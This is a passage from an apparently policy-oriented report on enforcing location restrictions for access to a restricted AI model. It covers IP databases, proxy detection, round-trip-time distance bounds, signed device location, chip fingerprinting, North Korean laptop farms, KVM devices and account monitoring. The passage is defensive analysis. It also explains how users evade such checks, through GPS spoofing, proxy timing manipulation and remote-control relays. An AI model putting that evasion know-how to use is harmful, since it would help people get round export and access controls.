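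These error rates describe ordinary connections. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, because a VPN or shared equipment was the likely explanation. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) covers addresses whose database locations conflicted with measured reply times. The databases listed a different country for about 30% of the addresses whose locations the paper corrected. They placed too many of these addresses in Britain, France and Germany, and too few in China. The 30% figure is not a general error rate, because the sample consisted of suspicious addresses, but those are the addresses that matter most to a provider enforcing a restriction.

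Even a perfect database would not expose a VPN user, because it would correctly give the location of the VPN's server.

### Recognising VPNs and proxies

A provider can buy lists of addresses that belong to VPN companies and data centres. VPN addresses are fairly easy to list because many customers share a few of them. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) describes a method for finding addresses with unusually many users and tests it against two proxy services. For one, a security service for businesses, more than 99% of the traffic came from such addresses in 79% of the countries where the service was popular. For the other, the share was above 70% in three-quarters of the countries where it was popular.

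Mobile operators also put many subscribers behind one address, so heavy sharing of an address doesn't prove that it belongs to a VPN. A list of shared addresses would include many permitted users, as well as employees whose companies require them to use the business service.

Residential proxies are much harder to list. Their addresses belong to real households, so blocking one also blocks the people who live there. *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest seller, Bright Data, operates over 72 million home addresses in 195 countries. Many belong to phones whose owners installed a free game or weather app containing proxy software, often without knowing it was there.

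AI agents that browse the web for their users make address lists even less reliable. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that some agents connected through US residential proxies whose addresses had good reputations, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always connected from Cloudflare's infrastructure in the European Union. An address check would therefore show a European location for an American using ChatGPT Agent, and a US location for anyone whose agent used the US proxies.

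**Timing the connection.** A provider can also look for a relay by comparing two reply times. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user in India who reaches a server in the United States through a VPN in Canada. The VPN server answers a low-level network test in 35 milliseconds (ms). A message to the user's browser has to continue to India, so the reply takes 250 ms. The 215 ms difference exposes the relay. On a direct connection, both replies come from about the same place, so the difference is small.

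Ramesh and colleagues set the threshold at 50 ms. Only 2 of 210 direct connections exceeded it, a false positive rate of 0.95%. Among VPN connections, 89% exceeded it in their own tests, but only 64% did among volunteers in 37 countries. Most of the VPN connections below the threshold used a server within about 1,050 km of the user. That weakness is tolerable for a location rule, because someone in China who wants to appear to be in the United States has to use a relay across an ocean.

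The method assumes that the user does not control how the relay handles traffic. A proxy company does control this, and it can change the timing of a few packets so that the two reply times look alike. When Ali and colleagues simulated this, an earlier detector based on reply times caught 8% of proxied connections, down from 99%. Proxy companies have not been seen using such countermeasures, probably because few networks try to detect proxied connections. If AI providers began to rely on the timing test, the companies would have a reason to start.

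Ali and colleagues also built a detector for websites that uses many features of a connection's first 20 packets, such as their number and spacing. It caught about 98% of proxied connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. Its precision, the share of flagged connections that are actually proxied, is lower when proxies are rarer. In one test set of 2,000 direct connections and 10 proxied ones, it flagged all 10 proxied connections and 4 direct ones, so its precision was 10/14, or 71%.

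Rule-breakers may be much rarer than that on a popular AI service. If one connection in 10,000 came through a residential proxy, then in a million connections the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 proxied ones and wrongly flag about 2,000 direct ones. Fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct. That might be good enough for choosing whom to check further, but a provider could not reasonably suspend accounts on this evidence. The 0.2% false-positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on four errors. In the test, the direct traffic was simulated browsing and the proxied traffic came from one company. Ali and colleagues did not test the website detector against countermeasures.

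### Location reported by the device

A provider can request a device's location. Phones determine theirs using satellite systems such as GPS, along with nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks. Most laptops have no satellite receiver and rely mainly on Wi-Fi. The laptop lists the networks it can detect, and a location service looks them up on a map. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the accuracy of satellite positioning at 3 to 100 metres and that of methods based on nearby transmitters at 50 to 500 metres in good conditions. Either would usually be enough to tell which side of a border a device is on.

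The device calculates and reports its own position, so a user who controls the software can change the report. Attestation helps because a provider can require an unmodified app and operating system, but it can't prevent someone from feeding false radio signals to an unmodified device. IAPS cites one demonstration of GPS spoofing that cost about $200 and an attack on network-based location that cost under $120. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course, and the ship's instruments did not detect it.

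*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an internet draft from June, proposes a hardware-backed extension to the attestation architecture of RFC 9334, in which one signed statement covers both a device's software and its location. Most of the design concerns servers, but it also covers users who must prove that they are inside an approved area before they get access. The draft is an individual proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted, and this version expires on December 15.

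Under the draft, the party that controls access sends a fresh nonce. A program on the device collects a position from a satellite receiver or mobile modem and computes a hash of it. The device's TPM then signs a statement that covers this hash, the nonce, the time, an identifier for the sensor, and the hash of the program itself. The verifier checks the signature and the software, then whether the position is inside the approved boundary. Moving the location from one statement to another would invalidate the signature. To protect privacy, the device can send a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that its position is inside the boundary without disclosing the position.

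Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that "[a] TPM can faithfully seal whatever data the sensor provides". If the receiver picks up a false signal, the TPM signs a false position. They therefore suggest four levels of trust. A single ordinary satellite position counts as low. The highest level combines cryptographically signed satellite signals (which Europe's Galileo system can now provide), a separate location statement from the mobile operator, and a check for implausible jumps in position. An attacker would have to deceive two independent systems at once.

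The operator signs only the location data, not the nonce or the device's key, so its signature shows that the operator vouched for a position but not that this laptop is there now. A provider would need some other way to link the modem to the laptop. The draft also leaves to future work how to defend against relays and how to decide which country a set of coordinates legally belongs to.

For a restricted model, a signed location would be useful mainly on phones and on company laptops with mobile modems. It would stop a casual user who changes a location setting, but would not reliably stop an organised group that owns the device and can put it next to a transmitter.

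### How reply time limits distance

Reply times avoid this weakness because the provider makes the measurement itself. It sends a challenge from a landmark, a server in a known place, and measures the round-trip time (RTT) until the device's answer arrives. If the signal travels at speed v, it covers at most v × RTT in that time. It has to go out and come back, so the device can be no farther away than half of this:

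d ≤ v × RTT / 2

The result is an upper bound on the device's distance. Any time the device spends preparing its answer makes this bound larger than the true distance, so the bound still holds if that time is ignored.

The bound on distance depends on which signal speed the provider assumes. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows up to about 100 km of distance. In a vacuum it travels about 300 km per millisecond, which allows up to about 150 km. Most internet traffic goes through fibre, but radio and satellite links can carry signals at nearly the vacuum speed.

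A landmark in Kansas City, near the middle of the United States, is about 1,040 km from the nearest foreign territory, in southern Ontario.

| Reply time | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Is the device in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | Yes, at either speed |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | Yes, but only if the signal went through fibre |
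| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | The reply does not settle it |

The cut-off is just under 7 ms at the speed of light and just over 10 ms at fibre speed. The right choice depends on whom the provider wants to stop. Fibre speed is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users, such as a student with a VPN, who can't arrange a private radio link across Lake Erie. A state agency might be able to, so the limit for that case has to be based on the speed of light, which no signal can exceed.

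The stricter limit excludes many honest users. A laptop in Denver is well inside the country but about 900 km from Kansas City. If it connects through fibre, its reply takes at least 9 ms even along a straight cable, so it can never pass the 7 ms test. Real cables also take longer routes. IAPS describes one from Moscow to New York that covers about 11,050 km, when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. From experiments with real reply times, IAPS expects that a test at the speed of light would often fail to confirm devices that are nearby, perhaps more than half the time.

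More landmarks would help with part of this problem. A landmark in Denver is about 900 km from the nearest point in Mexico, so a reply within 6 ms would place a laptop in the United States at either speed. A laptop in a Denver office with a good fibre connection could easily reply that fast, but one on a home connection often couldn't, because most of the delay occurs between the house and the internet provider's equipment. If that part alone adds 12 ms, the bound can't fall below 1,200 km at fibre speed, even with a landmark in the next street.

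A 20 ms reply is more useful if the provider permits Canada and Mexico and wants to exclude Russia and China. The nearest part of Russia or China to Kansas City is Russia's eastern tip, about 5,400 km away, and even at the speed of light the round trip takes 36 ms. A 20 ms reply therefore rules out both countries, though it can't show which country the device is in. If the provider also excluded Cuba, about 2,100 km away, a reply would have to arrive in less than 14 ms to rule out all three. The method is much more practical when the nearest excluded country is far away.

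A fast reply proves that a device is near, but a slow reply may also come from a nearby device, because congestion, a detour or a weak Wi-Fi signal can add delay. In an example from IAPS, the average reply to Seoul took 356 ms from Shanghai and 349 ms from Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A landmark should therefore measure several times and keep the shortest result. A later unsigned outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 measurements.

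A user can add delay but can't remove the delay that distance causes. Some systems estimate a device's most likely position from several reply times, and added delay can distort that estimate. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which researchers shifted an apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A provider avoids this attack if it uses the bound only to confirm that a device is inside the country, because added delay then only makes the user fail the test. The drawback is that the provider has to give a person with a slow connection in rural Montana the same "not confirmed" result as someone hiding abroad.

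**Cities near a border.** Detroit and Windsor, Ontario, are about a kilometre apart across a river. Light in fibre makes the round trip in a hundredth of a millisecond, far less than the ordinary variation in Wi-Fi delay, so no arrangement of landmarks could tell the two cities apart. Gdańsk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia are about 100 km apart. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply within about 1 ms, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or 0.7 ms, assuming the speed of light. A machine in a data centre might reply that fast, but a laptop at home almost certainly would not. Near a border, a provider must rely on the position the device reports, or on records such as the address of a customer's office.

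### Whose reply the landmark is timing

A distance bound applies to whatever machine sent the answer. Without further protection, a VPN server in Chicago could answer the landmark, and the provider would measure the distance to that server instead of the device. The answer therefore has to depend on a fresh challenge and on a key that only the attested device holds. A person in Minsk then gains nothing by sending a laptop's traffic through Chicago, because the challenge still has to reach the laptop and the answer has to come back. That is about 7,700 km each way, which adds more than 50 ms even at the speed of light.

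A TPM can take tens of milliseconds to produce a signature, and a 50 ms delay would add 5,000 km to the distance bound at fibre speed. To avoid this delay, the attested client could answer the timed challenge immediately using a short-lived secret, and the TPM could sign a record of the exchange afterwards. However, a modified client could send the secret to a helper closer to the landmark, so the provider can rely on the reply time only if it can rely on the attestation of the software.

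A relay can still defeat the check if the compliant machine is in a permitted country. If someone in Minsk sends prompts through an enrolled laptop in Chicago, the signature is genuine and the measured distance is correct, even if the laptop must sign every request.

The provider would still know from the check that a particular approved device inside the country took part in the session. It could revoke that device's approval and ask its registered owner for an explanation. The group abroad would need a real machine and probably a helper for each enrolled identity, which costs much more than a VPN subscription.

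### What research on chips adds

Most recent work on secure location concerns chips in AI data centres. The United States restricts their export, and officials want to know whether chips sold to a permitted country have stayed there. IAPS estimates that a system based on reply times and software alone would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expects determined adversaries could get around the system, but compares it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

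Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested reply times as a way to locate rented GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Using 168 measuring points around the world, they placed one chip, an Nvidia B200, within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations. The nearest point received its reply in 0.79 ms. They could place an older chip, which had no measuring point so close, only within 270 km. Precision depends heavily on the number and position of the measuring points. In a separate test with only 30 points, on a machine claimed to be in Sofia, the smallest distance bound was 3,168 km, and the measurements could not rule out Reykjavik.

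Alpay and Alpay also tried to identify the chip without a stored key. Tiny manufacturing differences affect how quickly each part of a GPU reaches each part of its memory, so the pattern of delays works as a fingerprint. On one chip under full load, the pattern hardly changed over six hours. They argue that the fingerprint defeats relays, because a compliant chip elsewhere can't reproduce the enrolled chip's pattern.

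The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. In the B200 test, the measuring points timed ordinary network packets sent to an open port, which the host computer could answer without the GPU. The certificate puts the fingerprint and the reply times in one record, but the timed packets did not carry the fingerprint. The fingerprint was also the same each time, so a dishonest host might record it once and resend it later.

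*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) addresses the replay problem by making the fingerprint depend on the challenge. The server sends a random number, which sets up a race between parts of the GPU, and the order in which they finish is the answer. A new number produces a different race, so an old answer is useless. On 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the method identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two runs.

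Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which makes the method hard to combine with a distance bound. A 1% variation in that time would create 29 ms of uncertainty, or 2,900 km at fibre speed. An attacker who made the chip run faster could use the time saved to hide a greater distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge both problems. They also say the method needs tests on more chips, at different temperatures and over a chip's lifetime, and that nobody has yet shown that an attacker can't simulate the answer.

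The distance formula still applies to laptops, as do the need for a device key and the rule that only a fast reply is informative. The 44 km result does not, because a data-centre chip stays in one building with an excellent wired connection, while a laptop may need more than 0.79 ms to get a message across its owner's Wi-Fi. A 500 km move is also less suspicious for a laptop than for a chip, because the laptop's owner may be on a business trip.

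Fingerprinting might partly work on laptops too. Tee and Happel adapted other researchers' technique for recognising ordinary computers through their web browsers, and the six-hour test used a consumer graphics card. An employer could record a laptop's fingerprint at enrolment and use it to detect whether someone had extracted the laptop's key and moved it to another machine. However, laptops run on batteries, slow down when hot and run other programs on the same processor, and the tests on data-centre chips don't show how reliable fingerprints would be under these conditions. For now, a provider would do better to rely on the TPM key and treat fingerprints as experimental.

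### Online gambling as a precedent

Regulated online gambling is probably the largest system that makes access to an internet service depend on the user's physical location. In the United States, each state decides whether to allow it, so an operator may have to accept a bet from one side of a state border and refuse it from the other. New Jersey's regulator, the Division of Gaming Enforcement (2013), adopted its internet gambling rules in September 2013.

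Under the New Jersey Administrative Code, players may bet online only while they are physically in the state. Every player accepts terms that allow the operator or the regulator to monitor and record their location, and that forbid them from letting anyone else use their account. Where players live does not matter, because the location rule, like Anthropic's, applies to where they physically are.

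New Jersey also regulates the companies that check players' locations. A guide from The Legal 500 lists location verification among the services that require a state licence. In November 2013 one supplier, GeoComply (2013), announced that its system had passed laboratory tests and won the regulator's approval after months of evaluation and a trial opening of the market. GeoComply had a product to sell, and approval does not measure how many players get through from outside the state. The announcement does show that a regulator was willing to test a location system before a market opened and to make the launch depend on the result.

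Jersey City is about a mile across the water from Manhattan, too close for reply times or an IP database with a typical error of several kilometres to tell them apart. A betting system that enforces the state line therefore has to use the position that the device reports and check that the device and its signals are genuine. Players accept this because they can't bet otherwise, and an AI provider could impose the same condition on users of a restricted model.

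The comparison is less favourable in other ways. A gambling operator has to identify its customers and pay them, so a player who cheats risks losing the money in the account. Someone who gets a harmful answer from a restricted model still has it after the provider discovers the breach. Gambling operators mostly deal with individuals on phones and home computers, whereas many requests to an AI model come from servers with no person at them to locate. Few people would hire a helper and maintain a computer in New Jersey to place ordinary bets, but a company or a state agency might make a similar effort to use a model it could not get any other way.

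## Finding out who controls a workstation inside the country

A computer can pass all the checks described so far while someone abroad operates it. Suppose a Denver company with access to a restricted model hires a developer who claims to live in Phoenix, and sends a laptop to the address the developer gives. Someone at that address only plugs the laptop in and keeps it online. The developer controls it remotely from China, using software or hardware attached to the laptop.

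The company is better placed than the AI provider to find the developer. The laptop is a managed workstation, meaning that the company controls its software and settings and can inspect them, while the provider mostly sees the requests the laptop sends.

### Laptop farms

North Korea has used this arrangement for years to earn money. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or borrowed identities, and helpers in the United States receive the employers' laptops. Investigators call a home that hosts these laptops a "laptop farm". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that the schemes bring in $800 million a year.

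Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms from her home in Arizona. She helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies, and the scheme earned more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Agents who searched the house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops, which she had labelled with the associated employers and identities. She had also shipped 49 devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. A location check might have exposed the devices abroad, but the laptops in her house would have passed it.

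In another case, Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers who hosted hundreds of computers. The workers they helped got jobs at more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million for the North Korean government, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Wang and five others in the United States received nearly $700,000 between them, or less than $7,000 for each company deceived. A foreign company that wanted a restricted model could easily afford that. The main downside for the helpers is the risk of prison, and Wang was sentenced to 108 months.

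Laptop farms now seem to be getting smaller. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026. The Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of about 187 devices, fewer than five per home. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes a shift to more farms with fewer laptops at each, so that losing one farm does less damage. An AI provider that served many employers might notice 90 of their laptops on one home connection, which no single employer could see, but five laptops could belong to people sharing a house.

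These workers mainly want salaries, but their jobs can also give them access to controlled technology. In early 2024, one of Wang's overseas partners spent more than two months accessing files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included files marked as controlled under US arms-export rules. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that a US federal agency has also hired a North Korean IT worker. An exemption for trusted partners, like the one in June, therefore depends on how well those partners know their own staff.

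### Remote-control software

A company can keep an inventory of the programs on its laptops and look for remote-control tools. The FBI lists several that North Korean workers use, including AnyDesk, TeamViewer and the management software IT departments use to maintain many computers at once. An inventory catches an operator who installs an ordinary product. A company can also approve one tool and block the rest.

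These tools have many honest users. IT administrators depend on them (*Impact of Network and Host Characteristics on the Keystroke Pattern*, 2020), and some disabled employees need another person or a program to operate the computer for them. It is therefore more useful to record whether a remote session was active when the laptop sent a request to the model, who started it and from where. An eight-hour session every working day is much harder to explain than a ten-minute session that the help desk opened after a support request.

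A virtual desktop runs in a data centre and the employee views it from another computer, so all use of it is remote. The company has to check the computer in front of the employee instead, and require an attestation from that computer before allowing it to open the desktop.

### Attached hardware

An operator can avoid installing anything by plugging a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) device into the laptop, which treats it as an ordinary keyboard, mouse and monitor. The device sends the screen image over the internet and passes back the remote user's keystrokes. The laptop's software does not change, so a software inventory finds nothing and the start-up measurements still match. Microsoft's incident responders found that North Korean workers had used such devices to get around software that monitors computers for signs of attack.

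USB devices report their maker and model to the laptop, and monitors send a similar description. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting IP KVMs*, found that one of two IP KVMs gave its name over USB and the other in its monitor description. Ullrich knew of no security product that checked monitor descriptions. However, the device's owner can change these names, in one case by editing a settings file.

A stricter company could issue its own keyboards and monitors and block everything else. That would stop an unfamiliar device but not one that copies the identity of an approved model. It would also block monitors that home workers bought themselves and special keyboards that people need because of a disability. KVM devices have legitimate uses, such as repairing a server that has crashed, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1219.003 Remote Access Hardware* notes that a company's policies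 may allow them.

A KVM device can be more suspicious when it appears alongside other unusual equipment or activity. At a financial firm, investigators found one on a new employee's laptop within hours of the laptop's delivery to a home, according to Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT*. The laptop had moved from a travel router to home Wi-Fi and then to a wired connection, and it had a video capture card that could play any footage in a call as if it came from a webcam. Vega's *DPRK Remote Worker Investigation* (2026) adds that most account activity took place around midnight UTC, which is morning in East Asia. A new employee would struggle to explain all of this equipment together, although an IT specialist might own any one piece of it.

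### Input timing

Distance delays a remote operator's keystrokes even if the hardware is well disguised. Amazon reported the best-known case of a company noticing such a delay. A staffing agency had hired an administrator who was supposedly in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, from heise online, reports that the laptop's security software raised an alarm because keystrokes took 110 ms, instead of a few dozen, to reach Amazon's servers. Amazon watched the worker for a few days, examined the job application and ended the arrangement. The laptop was in the home of a woman whose sentence and number of victims match Chapman's.

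A delay of that size is plausible for an operator in East Asia. Phoenix is about 10,000 km from Dandong, on China's border with North Korea, so a signal in a straight fibre would take 50 ms each way. It is less clear what Amazon's software timed. A laptop can record when a keystroke arrives, but not when someone pressed the key in another country. If every keystroke arrives 50 ms late, the gaps between keystrokes stay the same and the typing looks normal.

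A constant delay shows up when the user has to react to something. Suppose a window appears at an unpredictable moment and asks for a key press. The time until the laptop receives it is roughly

t = r + 2d / v + p

Here r is the user's reaction time, d is the distance between the user and the laptop, v is the signal speed, and p is the time the equipment needs to process the picture and the keystroke. For a local user, d is zero. For an operator in Dandong, the middle term adds at least 100 ms at fibre speed. If the operator reacts in 250 ms, the response takes at least 350 ms, but a slower person in Phoenix might take just as long. Repeating the test averages out random variation but does not remove differences between people. The company could compare employees with their own earlier results, but this would not expose a worker who has been abroad since the first day, because the earlier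 results would include the same delay. The company would need a baseline from a test in person.

Uneven delays are another clue, because a network can bunch keystrokes together or spread them out, but virtual desktops produce the same effect. SlashGear's *An Amazon IT Worker Was Outed As A Fraud* lists other innocent causes of slow input, including old keyboard drivers, background software and key filtering, which some people use because a disability makes them press keys by accident.

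Timing misses operators who are close to the workstation. Someone in Mexico City controlling a laptop in Houston would add only about 12 ms of delay at fibre speed. Timing also helps little when a user pastes in prompts or leaves a coding agent to send requests for hours. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said the company would have missed the worker if it had not been looking for North Koreans. Timing started a successful investigation in that case, but one case is not enough to estimate how many honest workers the same alarm would flag.

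### Presence checks

A company can instead require someone to be at the laptop. The simplest method is a security key that signs a login only after someone touches it. Remote-control software can't supply the touch, so this stops an operator who has no helper at the machine. Amazon requires a physical key, a PIN and a trusted device, according to *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025).

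A laptop farm has a helper who could touch 90 keys once each morning, though it would be tedious. If each laptop required a touch every hour of an eight-hour day, the helper would have to make 720 touches, or one every 40 seconds. With five laptops, the helper would have to make only 40 touches a day, so the move to smaller farms weakens this check. Hourly touches would also interrupt long automated jobs and burden people with limited hand movement.

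The company must also make sure that the key is plugged into the laptop itself. Some remote-desktop products let people touch a key at their own computer and pass the response to the distant one. This is useful with virtual desktops, but it would let an operator keep the key in China. A fingerprint reader is better evidence than a key if the company enrolled the right person's fingerprint. Enrolling people remotely is risky because the FBI reports that North Korean workers pay Americans to submit fingerprints for them.

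**Video calls** have similar problems. A surprise call can expose an operator who looks nothing like the person hired, but some helpers are paid to appear on camera, and the video may be a recording. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes hackers who played recordings of earlier victims in fake meetings to deceive people who knew those victims. The hackers were stealing cryptocurrency, but the same trick could work on an employer.

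Asking the employee to read out a random code from the laptop's screen would defeat a recording but not a remote operator, who can see the same screen. The company could ask the employee to film the laptop with a phone, showing the code, the ports and their own face. A helper would then have to look like the person on file and unplug any suspicious hardware first. Employees who share a home or have no private room to work in may reasonably object to filming.

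**Meeting in person** gives the strongest evidence. The company can check the employee's identity document, inspect the laptop and enrol a fingerprint. Amazon now holds more interviews in person, and Schmidt told Kell that working in an office makes it very hard to use someone else's identity. But an American who has rented out their own identity could attend the meeting and hand over the laptop the next day. Schmidt also said impostors write noticeably worse code in the office than they submit remotely, so a short work task during the visit might help. Visits are expensive for people who live far away and difficult for some who are ill or care for relatives.

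The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable and that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives. It recommends combining weaker signs. Suppose 5% of a company's honest staff have remote-control software and 5% have an unfamiliar device attached. If the two were unrelated, only 0.25% would have both, or 25 people in a company of 10,000. But IT administrators are likely to have both, so the true number would be higher and administrators would make up much of the flagged group. The company could not clear them by job title alone, because the impostor at Amazon was also an administrator.

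### Technology control plans

Most of these difficulties arise because the laptop is in someone's home. Companies and universities that handle other export-controlled technology often avoid this problem with a written technology control plan, which lists the controlled items, who may use them and where. Those people receive a briefing and sign the plan. They work in a locked room or a separate part of a building, often on dedicated terminals cut off from the wider network, and logs record who entered and what they opened. US rules generally require a plan when a foreign national works at a defence contractor cleared to hold classified information.

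*Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out similar controls in detail for deals that could give people linked to certain countries access to Americans' bulk personal data or to government-related data. An organisation must name a person responsible for security, approve all hardware and software before use, and update its inventory at least monthly. It must also block connections by default, promptly remove the access of people who leave, and keep logs for at least 12 months.

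Those rules would need changes before they could cover an AI model. For personal data, they exclude ordinary workstations that do not usually handle records in bulk. A person using a restricted model may ask one question at a time from such a workstation, so a similar exclusion would leave out the computers that matter most.

Remote control is much harder in a controlled room, because staff can inspect the terminals for attached hardware and the AI provider can accept requests only from keys held in those terminals. An authorised person could still carry questions in and answers out. But if staff ban phones and storage devices from the room, that person would have to rely on memory or handwritten notes, which are far too slow for collecting the thousands of answers needed to train a rival model.

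### From a lab's staff to its customers

The case for such plans is strongest for AI labs' own staff. Some employees can reach model weights, unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards, so one impostor could do more damage than a subscriber. The lab already issues the laptops and controls the buildings. A list of named users for each model would also let the lab quickly remove anyone a government order excluded. In June, such a list would have helped Anthropic with its foreign employees, though not with customers whose nationality it did not know.

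A control plan based on named people can also be less drastic than a nationality ban. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that vetting staff based on risk would let US labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. A control plan could apply this approach by giving each person access to specific systems. The lab would still have to apply the plan fairly and comply with discrimination, employment and privacy law.

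The main objection is that researchers use models throughout the day, so moving all of that work into locked rooms would slow a lab down badly. A narrower plan could reserve the rooms for weights and the least restricted models, and allow other models on managed laptops.

A vetted company could follow the same plan if few of its staff needed the restricted model. A bank, for example, might give access to 20 security specialists who share a room and use dedicated terminals. A software company with 5,000 developers working from home could not do this, though it could name its users and check their laptops. The AI provider could write these duties into the contract and require a device key and a user's name with every request, but it would still rely on the customer to hire the right people and report problems honestly.

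Hardly any of this is practical for members of the public. A subscriber owns the computer, has no employer to inspect it and may reasonably refuse to let an AI company list the programs on it. On Android, Google's Play Integrity can report whether other apps may be capturing or controlling the screen, but a browser can't do the same for a home computer.

| Check | A lab's own staff | A vetted company | A public subscriber |
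|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of remote-control software | Yes | Yes, on laptops the company manages | No, apart from limited checks on phones |
| Attached hardware | Yes, with a list of approved devices | Yes in an office, less reliably at home | No |
| Input timing | Yes, with a baseline taken in person | Possible, if the company takes a baseline | Weak, because there is no baseline |
| Touch on a security key | Yes, several times a day | Yes, several times a day | At login |
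| Live video | Yes | Yes, if the employer runs it | Only for a few suspicious accounts |
| Meeting in person | Yes | At enrolment | No |
| Controlled room | For weights and the least restricted models | For small teams | No |

A provider could audit a vetted company by asking to meet some of its named users in person, but a small sample would probably miss a rare impostor. If operators abroad controlled 2 of 200 users' laptops, a random sample of 10 users would have only about a 10% chance of including either. Even a sample of 100 would miss both about a quarter of the time. For the most sensitive models, the provider would be safer meeting every user once before granting access and keeping the number of users small enough to make that affordable.

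## Monitoring sessions and linking accounts

An AI provider has records of how every account uses its model, although it cannot inspect a subscriber's computer as an employer can. Each request comes with an internet address, a time and an account name. The provider also knows how the customer pays and, unless it has agreed not to store prompts, what the customer writes. These records cover members of the public as well as companies, and collecting them requires no new software on the user's device. However, they are circumstantial evidence, and honest users produce many of the same patterns as rule-breakers.

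### Signals from one account

Online services commonly look for "impossible travel" to detect stolen passwords, and a provider can use the same check for a location rule. If two requests come from places a distance d apart, and the time between them is t, a single user would have had to travel at a speed of at least

v = d / t

Suppose an account sends a request from Chicago and another from Shanghai two hours later. The cities are about 11,300 km apart, and an airliner flying at about 900 km/h would need more than twelve hours. Either one of the IP addresses gives the wrong location, or two people or machines are using the account.

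The provider has to allow for location errors in its address database, which are typically around 200 km on mobile networks. A phone that switches from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network may appear to move 200 km in ten minutes, or 1,200 km/h. Ignoring jumps of less than 1,000 km would remove most of these false alarms. The check would then miss any trip from Vilnius to Minsk, about 170 km away, but an ordinary car journey between them would be too slow to trigger it anyway.

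Long jumps in location can also have innocent causes. An employee in Denver may use a laptop through a company VPN in Frankfurt and a phone on the local network, so the account appears on two continents in the same minute. A coding agent on a rented server in Virginia can make an account appear there while its owner is working in Toronto.

The check also misses someone in Shanghai who always connects through the same VPN server in Chicago, because the account never appears to move. It catches that person only if the VPN fails and a request goes out directly. The Shanghai address is then more informative than the apparent travel speed, since people in Chicago rarely have a reason to connect through Shanghai. However, some emigrants use services that route their traffic into China to watch Chinese television.

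A website can also read the time zone set on a visitor's computer, and Anthropic put a hidden time-zone check in its coding tool, Claude Code. A Chicago IP address with a clock on Shanghai time suggests a VPN, but the user may be a traveller who hasn't reset the laptop or an employee who keeps head-office time. The offset from UTC is ambiguous on its own, because Beijing shares its offset with Singapore and Perth, and Minsk shares its offset with Istanbul. The zone name is more specific, since computers list Shanghai and Singapore separately, but a user can change the setting in seconds.

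Hours of activity are harder to change. Suppose an account with a Chicago address is active from 01:00 to 10:00 UTC every weekday in December. That is 09:00 to 18:00 in Shanghai, a normal working day, and 19:00 to 04:00 in Chicago, which would suit a night worker or a developer with clients in Asia. Holidays may help separate these cases. An account that goes quiet during China's National Day holiday in the first week of October and stays busy over Thanksgiving looks more like one used from Shanghai, although the developer with Asian clients might keep the same calendar. A coding agent that runs all night has no such pattern, and neither does a customer's server with visitors from many countries.

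Browsers normally send a list of preferred languages with each request. *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, includes these lists along with hashed IP addresses, and warns that researchers could combine the two to link one person's conversations. Language is less useful for locating that person, because millions of people in the United States speak Chinese, Russian or Persian at home, and an engineer in Shanghai may write every prompt in English.

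A card number identifies the bank that issued the card, and usually the bank's country. But a student from Shenzhen may keep using a Chinese card in Texas, and a Belarusian who has moved to Warsaw may keep an account in Minsk. The people the provider most wants to find can also avoid this signal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes reseller networks that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards.

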